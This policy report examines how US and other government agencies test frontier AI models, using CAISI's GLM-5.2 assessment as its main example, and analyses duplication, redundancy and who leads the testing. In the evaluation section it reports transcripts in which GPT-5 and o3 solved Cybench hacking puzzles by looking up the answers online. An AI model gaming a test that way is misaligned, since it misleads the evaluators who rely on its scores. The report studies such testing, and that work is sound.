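# Coordinating frontier AI testing and evaluation data across government agencies

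## What government testing of frontier AI involves and who does it

Governments have begun to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, much as they test cars or medicines, though mostly without the legal powers they have over those products. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, and whether it is reliable enough for official work. Each of these tests, called an evaluation, is a structured way to assess what a model can do or tends to do, with a stated scoring method.

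In the United States the main tester is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier, so five developers then had agreements. By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Several other federal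 bodies also take part in testing, and because the centre has so little money, it matters a lot whether they can all use one another's work.

### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has enough detail to follow an evaluation through every stage. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters and run a copy.

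Testers first have to obtain the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check the set-up, it reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced the results. Closed models are harder to obtain because the developer keeps the weights and testers need its permission. For comparison, CAISI tested three closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, it used versions of these models without the system-level filters that block dangerous requests, because a refusal caused by the filters can hide an ability. The refusals that developers train into the model itself stayed active. When CAISI tested the safeguards, it used the public versions.

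An agency can pass on an open-weight model and its settings to anyone, but for a closed model it has to share access instead. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, so a second agency could in principle join a test instead of asking the developer for another copy.

Next the testers choose a test set, which consists of questions or tasks with their answers or scoring rules. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, separates automated benchmarks from red-team testing, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, and from evaluations of agents, which use tools over many steps. CAISI did some of each. One of its public test sets, ExploitBench, has 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the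 model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. PortBench is a held-out test set, which CAISI keeps private so that nobody can train a model on it. Its tasks involve rewriting a software tool in a different programming language.

The gap between two models' scores can be wider on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, which is private, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The wider gap would be expected if GLM-5.2's training data included some of the public problems, but the two tests also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require.

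Good held-out tests take a lot of expert labour. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the Commerce centre, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Agencies can share public test sets freely, but a held-out set loses its value if it leaks. Its owner might therefore lend it to a few testers under strict rules, or keep it and run it for them on request.

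The testers then run the test in a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory, limits its time and tokens (short pieces of text), and scores the results. CAISI used Inspect, a package from the UK's AI Security Institute, with a simple agent that lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and try again. For PortBench, CAISI set a limit of one million weighted tokens, counting output in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%.

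Such settings affect the score. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. This is a small example of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. CAISI also warns that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Another agency can hardly interpret a score without the harness code and settings, which are probably the easiest thing to share because they contain few secrets. However, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

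Software scores some tests automatically, while a second AI model grades the answers on others. In ExploitBench, software checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the target program to running the attacker's code. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of those available, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Scores from either method can mislead, because some problems can't be detected from scores alone. When CAISI reviewed transcripts, the step-by-step records of what models did, from a set of 40 hacking puzzles called Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 had. Agencies that share results therefore have good reason to share transcripts too, though a transcript of a successful attack is dangerous and needs more protection than a score.

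A percentage on one test is hard to interpret on its own, so CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated these values from results across 15 benchmarks and 35 models. GLM-5.2's estimated overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. With the task-by-task results, another agency could place a new model on the same scale. That agency would still have to decide how much ability is too much, which depends on the threat it is worried about and what it knows about likely attackers.

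The last step in testing is the report. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 online, with the settings in an appendix. The centre has since stopped publishing such reports, and Congress started asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News. Some results will be kept secret deliberately. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects that developers will learn how their models score on a new classified cyber test, but that the public and many security staff at critical infrastructure firms will not. She accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A full report for officials with clearance and a shorter public one would meet part of her objection.

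### Three purposes that need different tests

The GLM-5.2 assessment had a national security purpose. In that kind of testing, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, so testers try to find the most a skilled user could do with it. They remove safeguards where they can and work hard to elicit the model's full capabilities.

An agency choosing an AI tool for its staff, such as a benefits office that wants software to summarise claims, needs to test the product as the vendor sells it, safeguards included, on documents like its own. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) sets out what the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires of federal agencies. Before deploying "high-impact" AI, an agency must test the system in conditions that resemble real use and write an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency examines. The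 agency must also monitor the system after deployment. Its contracts must leave it free to test, which vendors' terms do not always allow. The paper describes a law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product.

They also argue that benchmarks cannot show whether a tool improves a service, because that requires a comparison with a control group. Even trials with real users can be hard to interpret. In a NIST pilot of seven AI applications, field testers rated one application's risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators who reviewed its output rated the risk at 3.58.

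A third purpose of testing is to enforce the law. A regulator has to show that a particular product, as the company supplied it, broke a stated rule, and the company may contest the method in court. The regulator therefore needs a legal standard to test against and a record of the test that the company can examine. American car regulation works roughly this way. The federal government crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, but there is no federal equivalent for frontier models.

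One agency's result may therefore cover only part of what another agency needs to know. The benefits office cannot use CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 with its filters off to determine how often the public version will refuse a legitimate request. Both agencies could use the same harness and many of the same tasks.

### Who does the testing

Most of the US bodies below meet in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security testing experts convened by the Commerce centre. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

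| Body | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Commerce centre (now CAISSI) | Agreements with developers; test sets and evaluations; the chair of the TRAINS Taskforce |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Expertise in attacking and defending networks; the decision on which models pass a classified cyber threshold |
| Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories | Nuclear and other weapons-related science; computing; pilot AI testbeds at the Oak Ridge and Sandia laboratories |
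| Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Knowledge of threats to civilian networks and critical infrastructure |
| Department of Defense, through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Knowledge of military uses and conventional weapons |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biomedical expertise |
| General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer | USAi, a platform on which agencies try out commercial models |

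NIST describes the taskforce members' contributions only in general terms, as expertise, infrastructure and resources. The entries for Homeland Security, Defense and NIH are therefore inferred from what those agencies do, and each may do more or less of the testing than listed.

The NSA's role is new. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), and critics already object to it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, which left it unclear which models are covered.

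The bodies also differ in stability. Ho and colleagues think Energy's testbeds are more likely to continue than the Commerce centre's programmes, because the testbeds are inside the national laboratories and do not depend on reorganisations at Commerce. The centre's recent history supports their view. One director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

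Other governments organize testing differently. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does much of the country's frontier testing. It tests models for serious security risks but has no power to block a release. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, so its tests have to be sound enough to use as evidence. Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024 within the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, works with several ministries and has focused on guidance for evaluation and red-teaming.

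### Duplication, overlap, fragmentation and gaps

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the term "fragmentation" when several agencies are involved in one broad area of need. Testing for cyber capability is fragmented in this sense. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury share responsibility for the new classified test, while the Commerce centre has its own cyber tests. Fragmentation can be sensible if the agencies bring different knowledge and talk to each other.

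Agencies or programmes overlap when they have similar aims or activities, and this may be happening within NIST. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which gives developers unseen data to test their models on, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. CAISI also measured models' capabilities on unseen data, though mostly in other subjects.

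Duplication is a narrower term, meaning that agencies do the same work for the same users. For example, the NSA and the Commerce centre would duplicate work if they ran the same hacking tasks on the same unreleased model and sent the results to the same White House officials. There is no public evidence that they do, but an outsider could not tell because the NSA's test is classified.

A gap is a risk that nobody tests, perhaps because each agency assumes that another has it covered. Harm from AI systems that Americans use every day is probably one. NIST began to study it in the pilot of seven applications, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence of a follow-up, and they say that CAISI's focus moved towards the capabilities of foreign models. The executive order does not fill the gap. It centres on cyber capabilities and imposes no universal duty to test, as Biometric Update's *Trump’s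 frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out. A developer outside the voluntary arrangements could release a model that no US agency had examined.

Poor coordination wastes the time of already scarce specialists. If chemists at one agency rebuild a test that another agency already has, some other danger goes without a test. Taylor (2026), who set up the Commerce centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools.

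Separate testing routes also burden developers. NIST calls CAISI industry's primary point of contact for testing, yet the executive order creates another route, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to selected partners. A company could end up negotiating confidentiality terms and setting up secure access twice. If it supplies a version without safeguards each time, that version could leak from one more place. American agencies depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for all of this, so a company that tires of the requests can stop.

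Findings may also conflict. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published results that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because CAISI used some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones. Two agencies with different test sets and harnesses could disagree in the same way. Officials deciding whether a model was safe to use would then need the underlying records to tell whether the difference came from the tests or from how each agency ran the model.

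## Mapping the tests and deciding which repetition to keep

Agencies need a list of their tests before they can sensibly decide which to share, repeat or drop. A spreadsheet is enough, with one row per test and columns for the agency, the risk, the model version, the test set, the access level, the user of the result, the cost and the date. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a method for reviewing such a list. Reviewers find the repetition, list its likely good and bad effects, check those effects against evidence, and then choose what to change. GAO tried the method on food aid, not on AI.

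### Making the inventory

The people making the list first have to agree on what counts as one test, because the total depends heavily on the definition. In 2012 GAO counted 209 federal programmes in science and mathematics education at 13 agencies. The next year an administration committee counted 252 at only 11 agencies. It left out programmes with budgets under $300,000 but accepted more purposes, such as retraining teachers. For AI testing, a workable unit is one run of one test set on one model version for one user. The list will be long, but anyone can compare two rows column by column.

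Some columns need more detail than their headings suggest. The risk column should name a narrow risk, because "cyber" would group tests that measure different things. The model version needs a release date, since a developer may update a model without renaming it. The access level should state what the developer let the testers use, such as the public version or one without filters. The test-set column should also give the harness settings, because they affect the scores.

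The cost column needs two figures, one for building the test and one for running it, because agencies can share the building cost but pay again for each run. The user column names the office that will act on the result. It is the most useful column for telling duplication from overlap, because duplication requires the same users. GAO also suggests recording the law behind each programme and the congressional committee that oversees it, which helps predict who will object if someone proposes closing a test.

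Analysts can search for programmes by goal, beneficiary, service, agency or budget. Searching by agency or budget finds existing tests but not gaps, so it is better to start with lists of risks and of officials who need results, and to add an empty row for each risk that has no test. The inventory below is invented.

| Agency | Risk | Model version | Test set | Access level | User of the result | Cost of run | Date |
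|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaking into company networks | Model X, March release | Intrusion Set 1 | Filters off | White House security staff | $400,000 | April |
| B | Breaking into company networks | Model X, March release | Intrusion Set 1 | Filters off | White House security staff | $400,000 | May |
| C | Breaking into company networks | Model X, March release | Power Grid Set | Public version | Electricity regulators | $300,000 | May |
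| None | Wrong advice to benefit claimants | Model X, March release | None | None | Benefits offices | None | None |

Agencies A and B duplicate each other, because they ran the same tasks on the same model for the same people. Agency C overlaps with both because it is worried about the same kind of attack. But electricity regulators need to know what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, and they can't learn that from A's result. The row for benefit claimants is a gap.

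GAO recommends filling in a real inventory by starting with documents such as budgets and strategic plans, then using surveys and interviews, and finally asking the agencies to confirm the result. The TRAINS Taskforce, where most of the US testing bodies already meet, could send out the survey. For its 2014 review of consumer product safety, GAO sent a questionnaire to eight agencies and drew a diagram of the answers, with thicker lines between agencies that had more ways of working together. A similar diagram for AI testing would quickly show any agencies that test for the same risk but don't work together.

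Secrecy makes the tests harder to map. The NSA's cyber test is classified, and the names of the models tested may be too. Officials could keep the full inventory on a classified network and circulate a shorter version that lists only the risk and a contact for each test. GAO points out that an agency that can't see other agencies' work can still review its own. NIST, for instance, could compare its new evaluation programme with the Commerce centre's tests without anyone else's permission.

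### Finding out whether the repetition does any good

GAO's definitions describe how much agencies repeat one another but not whether the repetition is harmful, so the second step lists possible effects on how programmes run, what they achieve and what they cost. The food aid review shows both good and bad effects. None of the 18 federal programmes was meant to cover all of a household's needs, so families had good reason to use several. But local offices ran separate paperwork for similar benefits, and GAO found that little was known about whether 11 of the programmes worked.

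The third step is to look for evidence of those effects. In product safety, GAO found that two agencies regulated some infant carriers also usable in cars, and the agencies thought that combining their expertise improved oversight. For some recreational boating equipment, however, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible. Their staff talked only occasionally and informally, and GAO warned that unsafe products could go unregulated.

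A record of what each repeated AI test achieved would help reviewers decide whether to keep it. They could check whether the second test ever found an ability that the first had missed, whether the two results ever conflicted, and whether any official changed a decision because of them. If a repeat has run for several years and none of these has happened, it is probably a poor use of scarce testers, though a rare and very serious danger might not have come up in that time.

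In the fourth step, agencies can coordinate better, measure their joint results, write down who does what, merge programmes or end them. Merging does not always remove overlap. The State Department reorganised its arms control bureaus partly to remove overlap, but GAO still found some in 2009, partly because the department's manual did not make the bureaus' roles clear. The department updated the manual in 2011. In research on quantum computing and synthetic biology, which is closer to AI testing, GAO later advised agencies to agree on roles and identify the outcomes they wanted.

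Before recommending any of these changes, analysts should ask whether it would remove what GAO calls "necessary (or protective) redundancies". The guide gives little advice on how to recognise them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that some redundancies were good and others bad, but that it was hard to tell which was which, according to *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012). A body of theory on the question gives some help.

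### The argument over redundant agencies

Martin Landau, a political scientist, defended repetition in a 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that any agency can fail, but if two agencies do the same job, the public is protected unless both fail at once. Jonathan Bendor developed the idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985), and others have since put it in mathematical form. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling is lax about safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the problem.

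On this view, a second AI test is worth paying for because testers make mistakes, such as using weak prompts or misreading a refusal as a lack of ability. Another team that chooses its own prompts has a fair chance of noticing these mistakes.

The argument works best if each agency would work equally hard with or without the other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, dropped that assumption. In his model, a political leader chooses how many agencies to give a task to, and the agencies then choose their own policies or how hard to work. Several agencies can be less effective than one, because each has less reason to work hard when another may do the task. An AI testing team that knows the NSA will also examine a model might reasonably spend its time on something else. If the NSA's team does the same, both tests will be shallow.

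Ting also found that redundancy can help leaders when agencies' goals differ from their own, though it is less useful if even one agency broadly shares their goals. Leaders may not need redundancy if they can reassign the work of an agency that does it badly. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much real agencies slacken, but it suggests holding each agency accountable for its own result, so that none can slacken and rely on another's test.

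Legal scholars have debated a similar question about agencies with overlapping powers, which are common in the United States. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research by Farhang and Yaver showing that the average law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies. The article also notes that most joint policymaking is voluntary, with no order from Congress or the president.

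Jacob Gersen argued in 2006 that overlapping powers can produce useful competition between agencies. Jason Marisam argued in 2011 that agencies with overlapping powers most often leave the work to each other, though he also described arrangements inside government that help prevent duplication. Freeman and Rossi cite both. Both could be right, about different agencies. Agencies seem more likely to compete if each gets credit for finding what a rival missed, and more likely to leave the work to others if everyone shares the blame for a failure. AI testers who publish nothing and report to different officials get little credit for such findings.

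Freeman and Rossi think the word "redundancy" is itself misleading, because agencies that seem to do the same job often do it differently. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the commission tends to seek orders about future conduct and is independent of the president. Freeman and Rossi therefore distinguish four arrangements:

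- Agencies have essentially the same function, as in competition law. Cyber testing at the NSA and the Commerce centre is probably the nearest case in AI.
- Agencies have related parts of one larger job. In food safety, one department covers meat and another agency covers most other food. The division between nuclear and biomedical expertise in AI testing is similar.
- Agencies have different missions but must cooperate on some tasks, as park managers and border guards do along the frontier.
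- Every agency has to agree before something can happen, as when several must approve a power line on federal land. Any of them can then block it.

They conclude that coordination is usually more promising than merging agencies, although some mergers are clearly justified. Mergers are politically difficult because congressional committees are reluctant to give up oversight and agencies fight for their budgets. A merger can also destroy the benefits of having several agencies, which include wider expertise and insurance against failure. Having several agencies could make oversight harder or easier, since Congress has more of them to watch but each may report the others' mistakes. Biber (2012), in a response to their article, describes the choice as a balance between lumping decisions together and splitting them up.

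Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat how much agencies' powers overlap and how closely the agencies coordinate as separate choices. In their view, Congress improved coordination between bank regulators but failed to consider giving them more overlapping powers, which might have worked better. More overlap would have stopped banks from choosing the weakest regulator as their only one. Frontier AI developers could do the same, since American testing is voluntary. A company that can satisfy the government with one test from an agency of its choice has a reason to pick the most lenient agency.

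The main cost of repeated testing falls on the companies. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied infrastructure partnerships between government and private contractors in China, particularly what contractors spent on complying with the rules. They found that the burden tended to rise with redundancy, though not linearly. The study is only weak evidence about AI developers because infrastructure contracts differ greatly from AI testing, but a developer that has to arrange secure access for several agencies would face similar kinds of costs.

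### How much a second test adds

To put the insurance argument in numbers, suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of two tests misses it with probability q. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it with probability q². In practice the misses probably aren't independent, because a model that evades one test may well evade a similar one.

The correlation r measures how closely the misses go together. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each test has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The correlation is then the probability that both miss, minus q², all divided by q(1 − q). Rearranging gives:

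Probability that both miss = q² + rq(1 − q)

If q is 0.2, a single test misses the danger 20% of the time. Two independent tests both miss it 4% of the time, since 0.2² is 0.04. If the tests' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). The second test then lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points, half the 16-point reduction from an independent test.

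A second test therefore lowers the chance of a miss by q(1 − q)(1 − r). Suppose the repeat costs $400,000, like Agency B's run in the invented inventory, there is a 1% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and the government can prevent the harm if it finds the ability in time. The last column below shows how large the harm must be for the expected benefit of the repeat to equal its cost, leaving false alarms aside.

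| Correlation between misses | Both tests miss | Reduction from the second test | Harm needed to justify $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 percentage points | $250 million |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 percentage points | $500 million |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 1.6 percentage points | $2.5 billion |
| 1 | 20% | None | No amount is enough |

These figures are illustrative. The correlation is the hardest to estimate, because an agency seldom learns what it missed. Testers could estimate it roughly by running both tests on older models whose abilities have since become clear.

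The causes of a high correlation are easier to identify. If two agencies use the same test set, a wrong answer key affects both, and testers have found faults in widely used sets. The agencies are also more likely to miss the same things if they share a harness, prompts or a contractor, or if both test only the public version of a model and its filters hide an ability. Agency B's exact repeat would catch a badly configured server or a scoring mistake, but little else. B could check for such errors with much less work by rerunning a sample of the tasks.

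The formula also shows how much each agency's miss rate can rise before adding a second agency stops helping. Suppose one agency working alone would miss the danger 20% of the time, and both agencies put in less effort when they share the job. If their misses are independent, two agencies do worse than one when each agency's miss rate rises above about 45%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is only about 31%. Ting's worry is therefore most serious when the agencies also use similar methods.

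### False alarms

More tests also mean more false alarms. If two independent tests each wrongly flag a safe model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With four such tests, the chance is about 18.5%. In the United States, an alarm cannot by itself block a release, but it could delay the release, create more work for the developer and cause a dispute between agencies.

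Officials could reduce false alarms to 0.25% by acting only when both tests flag a model. But a miss by either test would then be enough to let a real danger through. If each test misses 20% of the time, both catch the danger only 64% of the time, so officials would fail to act in 36% of cases, compared with 20% if they used one test.

For grave dangers, it makes sense to treat an alarm from either tester as a reason to investigate before deciding what to do. Testers could compare transcripts and rerun the tasks on which they disagreed. This takes extra work, which is one reason not to repeat every test for every minor risk.

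### When sharing saves money

The savings from sharing are easier to estimate. Suppose n agencies need a test and each would spend F to build its own. Together they would spend nF. If they build one and share it, they spend F plus a coordination cost, C, which covers things like negotiating the design, arranging secure access and settling disagreements. Sharing therefore saves:

nF − (F + C) = (n − 1)F − C

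In an invented example, four agencies each face a building cost of $2 million. Building separately costs $8 million in total, and sharing saves $6 million minus the cost of coordination. If coordination costs $1 million, the agencies save $5 million, which is half the Commerce centre's annual budget. If coordination costs more than $6 million, building separately is cheaper.

Sharing a cheap test can cost more than it saves. If each agency could build its own for $200,000, the same $1 million of coordination would leave the group $400,000 worse off. A small team that needs only a set of simple questions should probably write its own. Sharing makes more sense for a test like DualChem, the chemistry test that took so much expert labour.

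The formula applies only if one test suits every agency without changes. If each borrowing agency spends A on adapting the test, the saving falls to (n − 1)(F − A) − C. In the example, if three borrowers each spend $500,000 on adaptation, the saving drops from $5 million to $3.5 million. Agencies must still pay for their own runs unless they accept someone else's result.

In 2012 GAO found that the armed services were developing combat uniforms separately, without joint criteria for performance and protection. GAO thought the Defense Department might have missed the chance to save millions of dollars, and that some troops might have faced greater risk. Congress later made it policy to move to a common uniform or family of uniforms. Agencies that test AI could make the same mistake if each pays for its own chemistry test without agreeing with the others on what a good one should measure.

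If all four agencies share one test, a hidden fault in it can mislead them all, a risk the savings formula leaves out. They could instead build two different tests and share both. At the same coordination cost, they would spend $5 million, compared with $3 million for one shared test and $8 million for four separate ones. If they ran both tests on each model, the extra $2 million would lower the chance of missing a danger from 20% to between 4% and 12%, using the earlier figures. That would justify the extra spending on a test for help with biological weapons, but hardly on one for clumsy summaries.

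Agencies should therefore share what is expensive to build, and repeat a test independently when missing a danger would be grave and the methods differ. In the hypothetical inventory, Agency A should share its intrusion set with the other two agencies, and Agency C should keep its own test because it has a different user. Agency B should stop repeating A's run if it has good grounds to trust the result. It could spend the $400,000 on a different way of testing for network intrusion, or on testing the risk to benefit claimants, which nobody has done. An agency would first have to accept responsibility for the claimants' test.

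## Choosing which agency leads

In the invented inventory, no agency tested whether models give benefit claimants wrong advice, and no agency would be blamed if one did. A government can close such a gap by naming a lead agency, which is responsible for a task whether or not its own staff do the work. One agency could obtain a model, test it, decide whether the result is worrying and act on it, but governments often split these jobs among several. In the United States, the main dispute is over who decides whether a result is worrying.

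### Four ways to arrange the work

A government can give the testing to one central body, as Britain largely does. Developers then negotiate once, and the same team tests every model, which makes results easier to compare from year to year. But a central body has more trouble getting specialist knowledge. Testing whether a model can help someone develop nuclear weapons, for example, draws on secrets that American law restricts to people with special clearance, and few of those people work at a measurement agency. If the central body misses a danger, there may be nobody else to find it.

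Alternatively, each risk can have its own lead agency, so that specialists in that risk do the testing. These agencies already have the expertise and the clearances, but each has to deal with every developer. With five developers and four agencies, that could take 20 agreements. A single body acting as the contact for everyone would need only nine, one with each developer and one with each agency. Some risks also fall under more than one lead. If an AI agent could hack a chemical plant and release a gas, the cyber lead and the chemical lead might each expect the other to test for it.

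A task force such as TRAINS is cheaper and needs no new law. Its members keep their own powers and lend it staff. But the chair can't order another department to run a test, and a member short of money may well take its testers back.

The last option is a coordinator in the president's or prime minister's office, who can settle disputes between departments, as the head of a small testing centre can't. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' budget requests, is also part of the president's office, so a coordinator with its support has some financial leverage. However, the coordinator has no laboratories, and the next president can abolish the post.

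The table gives a rough judgement of the four arrangements.

| | One central tester | A lead for each risk | Convened task force | Coordinator in the leader's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong in testing, weaker in weapons science | Strongest in each subject | Wide, but on loan | Little of its own |
| Security clearance | Needs time to build up | In place at security agencies | In place, though members may not share everything | In place for senior staff |
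| Legal authority | Depends on its founding law | Each agency's existing powers | None of its own | Over agencies, seldom over companies |
| Money | One visible budget, easy to cut | Part of several large budgets | Whatever members can spare | Small, but can influence other budgets |
| Developers' trust | One contact and one set of terms | Several contacts, perhaps including spy agencies | Depends on the chair | Depends on relations with the leader |
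| Independence | Depends on its parent ministry | Agencies may put their own missions first | Members can check one another | Weakest protection from politics |

Governments can combine these arrangements. In one sensible combination, a civilian body is the contact for developers, agencies with specialist knowledge run the secret tests, and the leader's office settles disputes. The United States had something close to this at the end of 2024.

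### The division of 2024 and its end

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024. It applied mainly to the government and not to companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in an archive of AI policies. Developers could choose whether to take part in testing. The memorandum divided the work by risk and also by secrecy:

- The AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce centre was then called, led unclassified testing before release for most risks, including hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It was also the government's main contact for developers.
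- The Department of Energy led the assessment of nuclear and radiological risks.
- The NSA had to develop classified tests of models' ability to help with cyberattacks.
- Energy, Homeland Security and the institute shared the planning of classified tests for chemical and biological risks.

The institute and the NSA both had cyber tests. The overlap was probably worth having, since the NSA could use secret knowledge that the institute had to leave out of its tests.

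TRAINS began a month later, chaired by the institute. NIST presented it as a way to put the memorandum into practice. Members would design new tests together, assess risks jointly and carry out red-teaming exercises. The taskforce's growth to more than ten agencies suggests that members find it useful to attend, but it doesn't show how much testing they do together.

President Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The new memorandum rescinded the earlier one, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, and *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary.

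The new memorandum is mostly about using AI. It aims to give national security staff wide access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry protect data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing. The briefing mentions no new division of testing by risk. Energy still has its nuclear scientists and their clearances, so its testing probably continues, but the instruction that made it the lead no longer applies. The presidential document behind TRAINS no longer applies either, though agencies can keep meeting without one.

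### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before NSPM-11. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models and gives some officials more power than others. "War Department" in the table is the administration's name for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

| Task | Who has it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Design a classified cyber test and a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury; War Department, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director | National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through the NIST director |
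| Make the "determination" about covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA director; other War Department officials as appropriate |
| Select "trusted partners" for early access | The federal government, together with developers | Nobody named |

The three departments had until 1 August to design the test and the framework. They must hear NIST's advice but need not follow it. The NSA director need not consult NIST or the Treasury about the determination. Section 3 does not name the Commerce centre. Energy and the National Institutes of Health could take part only as "other agencies, as appropriate".

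The order is unclear about what the NSA director determines. Clause (a) first directs the departments to develop the test and "determine the threshold" at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the director decides which systems meet the threshold. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) took the order to mean that the three agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

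The correct reading would matter to a developer whose model narrowly exceeded the threshold. The developer might need to persuade three departments that the threshold was too low, or only the NSA director. The public order doesn't settle which reading is right, though the classified documents may.

Under clause (b), developers in the voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also help choose those partners.

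Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and a developer that offered two days would still be within the limit. The period also ends before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If three agencies had to test the model one after another and split the time equally, each would get ten days at most, so it would help to agree in advance which agency runs which tasks.

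Clause (b) provides for access to covered models, but testers presumably need to use a model before they can tell whether it is covered. The order sets no period for this initial assessment, though the framework could combine it with the access in clause (b).

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release. Section 5 of the order makes all the work depend on funding from Congress.

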